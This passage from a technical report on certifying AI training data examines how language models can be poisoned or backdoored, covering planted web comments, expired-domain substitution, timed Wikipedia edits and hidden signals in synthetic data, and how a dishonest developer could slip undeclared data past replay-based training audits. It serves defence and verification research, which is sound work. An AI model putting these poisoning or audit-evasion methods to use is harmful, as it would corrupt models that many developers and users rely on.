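Half a million documents is not a reliable minimum either, because the researchers did not test the more effective trigger with fewer documents. All three models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus. For a corpus the size of Beam's, an attacker would need about 500,000 documents if the number matters and nearly 70 million if the share does.

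### Getting the documents into a corpus

Text that an attacker posts online may not reach a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments planted on other people's web pages would get through. They simulated the attack on saved pages from Common Crawl to avoid harming real sites. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the cleaning filters of Dolma 3, a later version of the Dolma corpus. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, the estimated share of pages on which a planted comment would survive all three steps.

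At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, and far fewer if they skipped pages without comments. Automated software could do this. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on one set of filters and some sites may block automated posting in ways that a saved page does not show.

Graf and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a rival. Before post-training, the largest model chose the favoured company 11 percentage points more often than a clean model did, even when only 0.001% of its training tokens were poisoned. After post-training, the gap was about 2 points. Unlike the agent backdoor, this effect faded more in larger models. Perhaps ordinary post-training corrects a general bias but not a backdoor, because the trigger never appears during post-training.

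### What a filter with 99% recall achieves

If a filter catches each poisoned document with probability *r* (its recall), an attacker who needs *n* documents to survive must get about *n* / (1 − *r*) to the filter. For 250 to survive, about 2,500 must reach a filter with 90% recall, 25,000 a filter with 99% recall, and 250,000 a filter with 99.9% recall. The attacker must plant more than this if crawling or ordinary cleaning removes some first.

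This helps most when the attacker's documents vary and the attacker cannot test them against the filter beforehand. Planting 25,000 documents takes more work than planting 250 and gives website owners more chances to notice. The steward would have to delete flagged documents unread, though, because the roughly 248 of 250 poisoned documents that the filter caught would be mixed in with the 58 million false alarms from the earlier Beam example.

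The calculation fails if the filter misses all the documents for the same reason. Suppose a filter catches every example of 99 known styles of attack and none of the hundredth. Its recall is 99% on a test with equal numbers of each style, but an attacker who uses the hundredth style still needs only 250 documents.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on poisoned fine-tuning data. Two of the filters, one based on word frequencies and one on a language model's judgement, caught every sample of an older backdoor attack. Neither caught more than 6% of samples from the paper's own attack, even when the language model had a full description of the method. A certificate should therefore report recall separately for each type of attack, and the steward should pay independent testers to try to beat the filter.

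If all 250 documents contain the same rare trigger, a steward who finds one can search for the rest. The search is less useful when the trigger is an ordinary phrase, because it also returns harmless documents. Finding the first one is difficult too, because a random sample is unlikely to include any of the 250 among billions of documents.

### Freezing the corpus

Datasets like LAION's consist of links, so a linked page can change between the steward's review and a user's download. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that ten such datasets included links to expired domains that anyone could buy. In 2023, buying enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B, would have cost $60. The researchers also replaced 1,000 images for each of ten targets in a private copy of LAION-400M,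 and a model trained on that copy mislabelled six of the ten targets as they intended.

The remedy is to publish a hash of each file at the time of review, so that a user's software can discard any file that no longer matches. Six of the datasets adopted this after the researchers warned their maintainers. Checking hashes prevents the substitution but can also discard a lot of harmless data. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Perceptual hashes would tolerate such changes, but an attacker can design an image to match a given hash.

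A steward could avoid the loss by storing the reviewed files and distributing its own copies, although it would then take on the legal duties of holding them. In either case, a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the steward reviewed it, so any poison already in the page at that time stays in the corpus.

### Waiting, and judging the source

Waiting before collecting new edits helps if someone maintains the page and can undo malicious changes. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and Carlini and colleagues could predict roughly when the software would copy each one. They estimated that an attacker who edited articles just beforehand could poison 6.5% of the English edition before editors could undo the changes. Most of the other language editions they examined were more vulnerable.

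Editors reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding a snapshot for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections would therefore leave a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute wait. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also make it hard to predict when each one will be copied. Neither measure would offer much protection against a comment planted on an abandoned blog, where it could stay for years.

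A steward could judge pages like these by their source. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or removing comments before filtering the rest of the page. They did not test either idea. Removing comments would probably discard little data, since so few pages have them, but the model would see less natural conversation. It also would not remove poison in the main text of a page or in code.

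A website's good reputation can mislead, because a new owner inherits it. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In the smaller of two datasets, the check flagged one domain, whose new owner was displaying advertisements. They found no sign of a malicious purchase in either dataset. A steward could run this check routinely, and the result suggests it would not raise too many false alarms.

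### Looking for copies and sudden changes

Attackers may plant the same text many times to save effort, but a filter for duplicate documents made no difference to how much poison survived in the comment experiment. Each comment was a small part of a different page, so the pages did not look alike overall. A steward would have to compare passages rather than whole pages. Even that would be weak against the agent backdoor, whose documents varied widely in subject and style.

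Another untested suggestion from Graf and colleagues is for a steward to compare successive crawls and look more closely at pages with new comments. Active websites get new comments every day, so this would flag many harmless pages. A more selective rule would flag the same unusual claim appearing on many unrelated sites within a short time.

Counting repetition against a document conflicts with another proposed defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image caption only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. The age of the copies might help to resolve the conflict, because agreement that built up over several years is harder to fake than agreement that appeared last month.

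General-purpose anomaly detectors are a poor substitute for these checks. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three on poisoned fine-tuning data, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary questions and answers.

### Training a small test model

A steward could train a small model on the corpus and see how it behaves, instead of searching the documents for poison. The gibberish experiments give this some support, because 250 poisoned documents affected the smallest model about as much as the largest. But the small model would have to be trained on the whole corpus, because a random tenth would contain only about 25 of the 250 documents, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few to have an effect.

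The tester also has to know what to ask. A steward worried about commercial bias can ask the model to compare rival companies, and the comment experiment detected this bias even in a model with 65 million parameters. A backdoor is much harder to find without the trigger. In the agent study, poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

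Tests on small models can also understate the danger. The agent backdoor worked on 13% of prompts in the smallest model and 93% in the largest. The backdoor barely appeared until post-training had taught the model the format agents work in, whereas the bias towards a company was clearest before post-training. A steward should therefore test the model before and after a short round of post-training.

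Audits of finished models have similar limits. Direct questioning of models by Draganov and colleagues raised an alarm in every test of a simple attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. It did much worse on models with a backdoor. Since nobody can guarantee that the training data is clean, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, for example by asking a person to approve risky ones.

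### Hidden signals in text written by models

Some signals have no content a reader could recognise. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from the teacher model that wrote its training data, even though the data appears unrelated to it. In a typical experiment, researchers tell the teacher to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. They keep only the numbers and fine-tune the student on them. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

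The effect occurs with text as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained a student model on a teacher model's paraphrases of ordinary text. The teacher had a strong preference for a particular animal, and the training raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even though the researchers had strictly filtered the paraphrases for accuracy. Someone who checked each paraphrase against the original would have found nothing wrong.

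*Phantom Transfer* turns this into an attack. The researchers used the attack to make models favour a country, a religion or a politician, and it worked even when the teacher and student models came from different developers. None of the 11 defences they tested, which included having another model rewrite every answer, reliably stopped it. A classifier trained on examples of the poison blocked one attack out of four.

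The risk may be smaller for a web corpus. All these experiments used fine-tuning, and in *Phantom Transfer* the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number: 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Few attackers could write 40% of a web corpus, but a company that sells synthetic training data might supply a whole dataset.

Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it usually weakened when they changed the instructions given to the model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later produced the effect in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* while training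 all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA is not essential.

Transfer of the preference was also much weaker between different models. When the teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those runs. Between two model families, only 14% of runs did so, with a median gain of 2.5 points. More complex traits may also be harder to pass on through text alone. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned a numerical task from unrelated text when it had the teacher's probabilities for each next word, but not when it had only the words the teacher chose.

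A whole dataset may reveal poisoning even when single documents reveal nothing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a method called SALVE, which searches for the written instruction that would make a model most likely to produce the dataset. For lists of numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats, SALVE recovered an instruction about a profound love of cats. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while most other methods never did.

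SALVE used the same model that had written the data, but a steward might not have access to that model. Suppliers of synthetic data should therefore have to state which model wrote it and under what instructions. The steward should also test each supplier's data before mixing it, because mixing could make poisoning harder to detect.

### One corpus, many models

A steward that supplies the same corpus to many developers also gives attackers a more valuable target. If 250 poisoned documents get through, every developer who trains on the full corpus receives them, and the attack takes no more effort than it would against one company. The hashes ensure that every developer's copy is identical, including the poisoned documents. Smaller datasets drawn from the corpus can contain them too. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely downloaded the largest image collections whole, but often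 used smaller ones drawn from them.

Graf and colleagues point out that the sources and cleaning tools of open corpora are public, so an attacker can test poisoned documents against the same filters, although nobody has measured how much this helps. A steward therefore has reason to keep some of its detectors confidential, as with the blocklists for hazardous text.

The hash and delay defences both assume an honest curator, but someone could bribe one of the steward's employees or break into its systems. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on a single root of trust and propose a public log of every version, like the one that records website security certificates, so that users can confirm they all received the same data. A log would expose a secret substitution for one customer but would not reveal poison in the official version. A steward could at least require two people from separate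 teams to approve each new source.

Using several stewards with different sources and filters would limit the damage from any one failure, unless they all collected the same poisoned pages. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that draws on several datasets for the same task and keeps a hidden trait out of the output if only a minority of them carry it. The method does not stop a model trained on one of those datasets from learning the trait.

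A certifier that inspects each developer's own corpus creates less of this risk than a curator that supplies one corpus to all of them, because the developers' data would differ. But if the certifier used the same classifier on every corpus, it would miss the same kinds of poisoned documents in each.

A central steward has an advantage once someone discovers an attack. With good provenance records, it could find everything from the same source, withdraw the affected version and warn every developer who had used it. Models already trained on that version would keep the backdoor, so the steward's contracts should require developers to record which version went into each model and to report what they did after a warning.

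## Certifying a corpus by sampling

A certifier cannot read a billion documents, but it can examine a random sample and calculate how common a hazard could be in the rest. This works well for frequent problems such as pornography, but poorly for detecting a few hundred poisoned documents. A certificate therefore has to state which findings came from a sample and which came from scanning every file.

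### What a certificate should contain

The developer's own record, like the earlier entry for the invented Example Science Text corpus, is not enough to show how many hazardous documents remain. Taken at face value, the error rates in that entry imply about 1,600. But nearly all the documents the filter removed were harmless, so if the false positive rate were 0.061% instead of 0.06%, the estimate would fall to zero. The certifier has to look at what is left. Its certificate, also invented, might look like this:

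| Field | Certificate |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Example Science Text, version 2.1.0: 1,998,781,600 documents, with one hash that covers all 4,000 files |
| Hazard checked | Biology definition 3 |
| Scan of every document | No matches with a confidential list of 2,000 dangerous papers |
| Sample | 3,000,000 documents, drawn at random after the developer submitted the hash |
| Review | A classifier flagged suspicious documents and biologists read them |
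| Reviewer error | The process caught 400 of 500 hazardous test documents mixed into the sample: recall 80% (95% confidence interval 76–83%) |
| Result | 2 hazardous documents found |
| Upper bound | About 5,500 hazardous documents in the whole corpus, at 95% confidence |
| Earlier attempts | None |
| Not checked | Poisoned documents; languages other than English; text inside images |
| Expiry | 1 February 2028, or as soon as any file changes |

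The certificate needs an expiry date even if the files don't change, because biologists may recognise new hazards and child-protection bodies add to their hash lists. A new version of the corpus needs a new sample, because its contents can differ greatly from those of the old one. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated that spam, pornography, gambling and similar material made up 35% of the Chinese text in a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and 80% in a 2026 one.

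### How large the sample has to be

Suppose a share *p* of the documents in a corpus break a rule. A random document is acceptable with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random documents are all acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is almost exactly e^(−*np*).

If the certifier finds no violations, it can calculate an upper bound on *p*, usually at 95% confidence. If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than one sample in 20 would come out clean. Setting e^(−*np*) to 0.05 gives *np* = 3.0, so the bound is 3/*n*. To bring it down to one in a million, the certifier needs about 3 million clean documents.

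If the certifier does find violations, the 3 becomes a larger number: 4.7 for one violation, 6.3 for two and 17 for ten.

The size of the corpus barely affects the bound on the rate of bad documents, but a larger corpus can contain more of them at the same rate. A bound of one in a million allows up to 1,000 bad documents in a corpus of 1 billion and up to 97,000 in a collection the size of Beam's 97 billion web documents. Reading 3 million documents at two minutes each would take about 55 people a full year, so software has to do most of the reading.

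In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish. If an attacker hid that many among 1 billion documents, a random sample of 1 million would contain 0.25 of them on average, and the chance of it containing at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a sample of about 12 million documents, or about 1.2 billion if the corpus had 97 billion. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poisoned document, which may read like ordinary technical writing.

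The table applies the same calculation to other hazards, using figures from earlier sections except in the first row.

| Hazard | Frequency | Random items needed for a 95% chance of including one | Can a sample certify the corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography in unfiltered web text (assumed rate) | 1 in 100 | 300 | Yes |
| Hazardous technical text left by a filter with 95% recall | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | Yes, as a limit on the amount |
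| Identifiable people's résumés in CommonPool | 1 in 76,000 | 230,000 | Yes, as a limit on the amount |
| Links to known abuse images in LAION-5B | 1 in 2.6 million | 7.8 million | No; compare every image with the hash lists |
| 250 poisoned documents in 1 billion | 1 in 4 million | 12 million | No |

Sampling can show that harmful material is rare in a corpus, but not that there is none. A low rate is reassuring when harm grows with the amount of that material, as it did with the unsafe images in Friedrich and colleagues' experiments. It is less reassuring for hazardous biology, because even if the sample shows there are at most several thousand hazardous documents, these could include the few papers that matter most. The certifier should therefore also search the whole corpus for papers it already knows to be dangerous.

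Zhang and colleagues used software that lists the most frequent character strings to analyse a full Chinese corpus and then a 0.25% sample of it. Analysing the sample took 148 times less computing time and gave the share of each category, such as adult content or gambling, to within about 4% of its true value. But it recovered only 77% of the strings found in the full analysis. A steward could use such a sample to measure how much pornography a corpus contains, but not to compile a complete blocklist from it.

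### Correcting for reviewer error

These calculations assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If only 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a reviewer who wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content will roughly double the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with reviewer error when it estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a daily sample, and people check some of its labels.

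When the reviewer's error rates are known, a standard formula corrects the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose the reviewer has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and flags 0.19% of the sample. The corrected rate is (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.1%. If the false positive rate were 0.15%, the corrected rate would be less than half that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends measuring the error rates on examples that both people and the model have labelled, and including the uncertainty in those rates in the final confidence interval.

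The correction becomes unstable when the reviewer's recall is close to its false positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a biology case study in which an automated reviewer could barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones. Several correction methods confidently ranked the worse of two models higher. A certificate should give the reviewer's error rates so that readers can spot this problem.

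The formula is little help with very rare hazards. In a sample of 3 million documents, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 3,000 false alarms, far more than two or three real cases. Specialists can read 3,000 documents in about 100 hours and discard the false alarms, but they never see the hazardous documents that the software missed. At 80% recall, a sample of 3 million is equivalent to one of only 2.4 million with perfect recall. Finding two hazardous documents then gives an upper bound of 6.3 / 2.4 million, or about 5,200 hazardous documents in the example corpus. The certificate's bound is 5,500 because it uses the lower end of the confidence interval for recall, 76%.

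### Sampling risky sources more heavily

A certifier can find more violations by taking more of its sample from places where it expects them. Pinterest gives each item a risk score and makes high-scoring items more likely to enter the sample, though even the lowest-scoring items keep some chance of selection. It then gives each sampled item less weight the more likely it was to be chosen, so that the heavier sampling does not inflate the estimate. For three kinds of rule-breaking content, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels. Relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide with an extreme setting as with a moderate one.

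Suppose a corpus of 1 billion documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and 900 of those are among the 10 million documents from biology sources. A simple random sample of 1 million documents would include about one hazardous document. If the certifier instead sampled 500,000 documents from the biology sources and 500,000 from everything else, the sample would include about 45, enough for a useful estimate.

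However, this weakens the guarantee for the rest of the corpus. If the certifier found no hazardous documents in either half of the sample, it could conclude that the biology sources contained at most about 60, but the other sources could still contain up to about 5,900. If it had found none in a random sample of the same size drawn from the whole corpus, the limit for the whole corpus would have been 3,000. An attacker who knew the sampling weights would also put poisoned documents in the sources that the certifier sampled least.

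Pinterest counts views because a popular violation does more harm than one that nobody sees. A certifier could similarly weight each document by how often it will be used in training. Reflection used its better pages up to about twice, so a page used twice should count double.

### China's acceptance tests for training data

China has numeric tests of the kind a certifier would need. They appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from TC260, the country's technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Two national standards, issued by the market regulator, SAMR, and the national standards body, took effect on 1 November 2025. SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) covers AI services offered to the public, and its *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training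 and fine-tuning data* (2025) goes into more detail on training data. The table combines their main tests.

| What the assessor tests | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Random; no minimum size | No more than 5% violations |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% free of violations |
| Training data, by keyword search or classifier | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% free of violations |
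| Data after filtering | At least 1,000 items | No violations, unless the developer has recorded them and kept them out of training |
| Personal data | At least 4,000 items | Consent or another legal basis for every item that contains personal data |

The basic requirements apply the 4,000-item and 10% tests separately to each type of data, such as text or images. SAMR's definition of a source includes website domains, data suppliers and open datasets. If more than 5% of a source's content breaks the rules, the developer may not collect data from that source or train on data already collected from it. The developer must also filter all the data from the sources that pass.

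The limit on sources is weaker than it looks because the standards set no minimum sample size. If a developer checked only 20 pages from a website where 10% of pages broke the rules, it would have a 39% chance of finding at most one violation and therefore passing the site.

The hand check is large enough for its purpose. A corpus that just passes, with 160 violations in a sample of 4,000 items, probably has a true rate below about 4.5%. But the check could easily miss rare hazards. Even finding no violations would show only that the true rate is probably below 0.075%, or 750,000 documents in a corpus of 1 billion.

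The 10% check covers so much data that chance hardly affects the result, which depends almost entirely on the software. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless documents would fail a clean corpus. One that catches only half of violations and raises no false alarms would pass a corpus in which almost 4% of documents broke the rules. SAMR recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and classifiers that cover every category of risk, but sets no minimum recall for either. One keyword list may not work for every corpus, because 96% of the unwanted terms that Zhang and colleagues found in 11 Chinese corpora appeared in only one of them.

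The limit on sources covers 29 types of content. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image and promoting separatism, as well as terrorism, pornography and false information. The others cover discrimination, commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and violations of personal rights such as privacy. Georgetown University's research centre CSET translated a draft of the training-data standard, SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), and points out in a note that this idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A steward that adopted the Chinese list would therefore also certify political conformity.

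None of the 29 types specifically covers knowledge useful for making weapons. In 2024, TC260 told developers to watch for the use of AI to create biological or chemical weapons, but it did not include this in the data tests. The 2025 basic requirements omit the warning. A paper on making a virus spread more easily would probably pass the data tests. The training-data standard recommends screening for poisoned data, but a developer can fail that item and still comply.

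Under China's 2024 document, a developer may assess itself or hire an outside agency, and submits the report when it registers its service with the authorities. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal reviews must sign the report. A developer that misses a requirement must explain why and how it plans to comply. The 2025 training-data standard is also meant for both self-assessment and outside assessment. In a note on the SAMR basic requirements, CSET finds it unclear how far the government can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies are competing so fiercely and updating their models so quickly.

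A steward could copy the structure of these tests, with a fixed sample, a pass mark and a rule for sources that fail. To use these tests for hazardous biology, it would need much larger samples and a minimum recall for the reviewer.

### SIEVE's machine-verifiable certificates

*SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates for datasets of computer code. Other people can check a certificate by repeating the test it is based on. A typical test is whether a program can be built from its source files.

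A sponsor submits the dataset's hash, the exact version of the checking program, the highest acceptable violation rate and the confidence level. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, then fixes a random number from which everyone derives the same random order of items, so the sponsor cannot choose which items to test. Volunteers run the checking program on the items in that order, and arbiters repeat the checks and publish the results on a "Confidence Card".

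The card contains a lower and an upper bound on the violation rate. The dataset is "clean" if the upper bound is no higher than the acceptable rate, and "dirty" if the lower bound has reached that rate. Otherwise the result is "pending" and testing continues.

The ordinary 3/*n* bound holds only if the inspector chose the sample size in advance. An inspector who checked the result after every document and stopped as soon as it was good enough would pass too many bad datasets. Mbodji and colleagues use a wider bound that holds whenever the inspector stops. By their formula, bounding the rate at one in a million takes nearly 7 million clean documents instead of 3 million.

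The published example contains a mistake. With 7 violations in 2,500 tested items, it gives an upper bound of 0.48% on the violation rate and labels the dataset clean because the acceptable rate is 0.5%. The method's own formula gives an upper bound of about 0.83%, so the result should be "pending". If violations continued at the same rate, the dataset would pass only after about 11,000 items had been tested. The method is sound, but the mistake is a good reason to have software recalculate every certificate.

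SIEVE assumes that the sample is random, that the checking program always gives the same answer for the same item, and that nobody changes the limits once testing starts. The second assumption is reasonable for building software, at least if the testers keep the same tools, but biologists may disagree about whether a paper is hazardous. A fixed classifier would be consistent, but the bound would then describe the share of documents the classifier flags, not the share that are hazardous, so the certifier would still have to correct for the classifier's errors.

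A sponsor could also resubmit a corpus until a sample passes by chance. The smart contract does not test the same hash twice, but changing a single file produces a new hash and a new sample. With the simple 3/*n* test, a corpus exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The example certificate therefore has a field for earlier attempts.

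Mbodji and colleagues interviewed 18 researchers and engineers about problems with code datasets, but have not yet tried SIEVE on real datasets. SIEVE's volunteers would publish their evidence so that anyone could repeat the checks. A developer would not allow this for a private corpus, and nobody should publish such evidence for hazardous biology. A certifier could instead keep the sampled documents in restricted storage and let a second approved inspector repeat the review there.

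## Proving that the model was trained on the certified corpus

A developer could have one corpus certified and then train its model on another, or train on the certified corpus and add more data later. Checking the files' hashes would not reveal either, because hashes do not show which files the training software read.

A complete proof has to show that the developer used the certified data and nothing else. Ruling out other data matters more for safety and is much harder. Suppose the developer of the invented Example Science Text corpus trains on version 2.0.0, from before the hazard filter ran. That version contains every document in the certified version 2.1.0, plus the 1.2 million that the filter removed. The model would pass any test of whether it learned from the certified documents. To rule out the extra documents, the certifier needs an account of every step of training, because a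 few hundred documents could enter at any of them.

### Committing to a corpus with a Merkle tree

A commitment is a short value computed from a body of data that does not reveal the data. The developer publishes the value before training, and any later change to the data causes a mismatch. A single hash of the whole corpus would do this, but anyone checking it would have to hash the whole corpus again. A Merkle tree, which arranges hashes in a hierarchy, lets the developer prove that one document belongs to the corpus without showing the others.

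Take a corpus of four documents, A, B, C and D:

1. Software computes a hash of each document.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, which gives AB. It does the same with C and D, which gives CD.
3. It joins AB and CD and hashes them to get the root, which the developer publishes.

To prove that C is in the corpus, the developer gives the certifier document C, the hash of D and the value AB. The certifier hashes C, combines that hash with the hash of D to get CD, combines CD with AB, and compares the result with the published root. If the developer had changed one letter of C, the result would not match the root. For the 2 billion documents in the example corpus, a proof needs only 31 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

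Someone who already had a copy of D could recognise its hash in this proof. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it.

A commitment does not show what the developer did with the data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a training ledger that links a Merkle root of document identifiers to the starting parameters, a chain of training records and the final parameters. An auditor can recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has altered the ledger, but the developer could have written false entries from the start. Unless the developer derives the identifiers from the text, it could also replace a document and keep its identifier.

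### Recording and replaying the training run

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that records a training run as it happens and repeats random parts of it. Training consists of many small updates to the parameters, each based on a batch of data. The software also keeps an "optimizer state", a set of running figures that influence the next update. The system works as follows:

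1. **Start.** A recording program on the developer's machine commits to the starting parameters and the training code. It also generates a random one-time number for the run. The verifier allows only one attempt for each number, so the developer cannot repeat a dishonest run until one escapes detection.
2. **Batch.** At each update, the program commits to the batch. One hash covers the whole batch, and others cover every passage of a fixed length, so a verifier can search for a particular text later.
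3. **Sketch.** The program records a sketch of the parameters before and after the update. To make it, the program multiplies the parameters by a fixed random matrix, which gives a much smaller set of numbers, and hashes the result. A change that leaves the sketch the same has to alter several parameters together, which makes it easier to find by spot checks.
4. **Replay.** A random number computed from the record decides whether to repeat the update, which happened 1% of the time in the tests. The program then runs the declared code on the declared batch and compares the results. The developer has already committed to its result by this point, so it cannot cheat only on the updates that will go unchecked.
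5. **Signature.** The program adds the hash of the previous record and signs the new one. It uses each signing key once, which stops anyone from rewriting earlier records.

The verifier computes the sketch of the finished model and looks for it in the chain. A certifier could also compare every declared batch with the certified corpus. Developers convert text to tokens and shuffle it before training, so the certifier would need to repeat those steps exactly.

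Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. They split the largest across two chips and trained it on 100 million tokens. The system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. Reflection's Beam has about 250 times as many parameters and needed 6,144 chips, so the overhead at that scale is unknown.

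In tests on smaller models, the researchers replaced, added and removed training text. The system detected nearly every attack on the scale of published poisoning attacks. However, the researchers had spread the altered text evenly over the run. If the program replays 1% of updates, the chance that *k* altered updates all go undetected is at least 0.99ᵏ. This minimum is about 5% for 300 altered updates, 37% for 100 and 90% for ten.

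A dishonest developer could therefore concentrate the undeclared text in a few updates. The 250 poisoned documents used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model came to about 420,000 tokens, and large developers often process millions of tokens in one update. The poison might work less well if the model saw it all at once, but the replay would probably miss that update. The bound also limits how many updates were altered but not how much each one changed the model, so it does not rule out a single update in which the developer swaps in a model trained elsewhere. A steward could ask for copies of the model saved at regular points in the run, and such a swap would probably appear as a sudden jump between two copies.

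A verifier with the training data and the model can check both that the declared data was used in training and that a particular document was not. A verifier with only the model's weights and the record can search for a given text, such as a dangerous paper, but cannot examine the rest of the data. This search finds exact passages, so it would miss a paraphrase. A certifier with confidential access to the corpus could run the first, stronger check even if the public saw only the weights. The record should stay confidential, as should answers about which documents are in a corpus.

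The main weakness is that the recording program runs on a computer the developer controls. Liu and Sharma protect its signing keys by obfuscating the program, and they assume that the developer cannot copy, imitate or modify it without invalidating the record. An AI agent, Kimi K3, spent eight hours trying to forge a record and failed, but the system has not had a full professional security audit. The assumption is reasonable for the academic leaderboard that Liu and Sharma built, but harder to justify when the suspected cheat is a large AI company with its own security engineers.

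### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a program on the developer's machine. It shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. The developer's software turns the calculation into a long list of equations and proves that the developer has values that satisfy all of them. With commitments to the corpus and the parameters, a developer could prove that an update used certified documents without showing the certifier the corpus or the parameters.

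Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model. Proving a million steps at four minutes each would take more than seven years on one chip, and pretraining steps are much larger.

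Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, propose a proof that avoids the work of covering the entire training process. Xia and colleagues describe another kind of proof, which certifies that a finished model performs as well as claimed on data an auditor chose. The work required does not depend on the number of training steps. But a model that had also learned from hazardous papers could perform just as well, so this proof cannot rule out training on other data.

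*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes a way to verify very large pretraining runs. The developer would commit to its dataset, starting parameters and model design before training, and to intermediate results during it. Devices on the network cables would record hashes of the traffic between machines, because otherwise a developer could submit a consistent record of a run that never happened. An auditor would then choose steps for the developer to rerun, and the developer would prove that randomly chosen parts of each calculation are correct.

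Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this system would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. They report that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) put the overhead of existing methods at about 500,000 times. The new estimate is lower mainly because the system checks samples instead of proving everything, so a few altered steps could again escape detection. Nobody has built the system. Its designers list 13 unsolved problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or "mixture-of-experts" models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only part of the network for each token.

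The design would suit a data steward in one respect, because a developer could promise before training that a named classifier would flag no more than a set share of the corpus, and later prove this from a random sample. But the classifier would have to be public, and publishing one that recognises weapons research would be unwise.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more flexible system, ZkAudit. The developer proves that a committed model was trained on a committed dataset, and auditors can later request other calculations on the model or the dataset. When a certificate expires, a steward could in principle use ZkAudit to run a new hazard classifier on the old corpus without seeing the data.

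### Secure chips and inspectors

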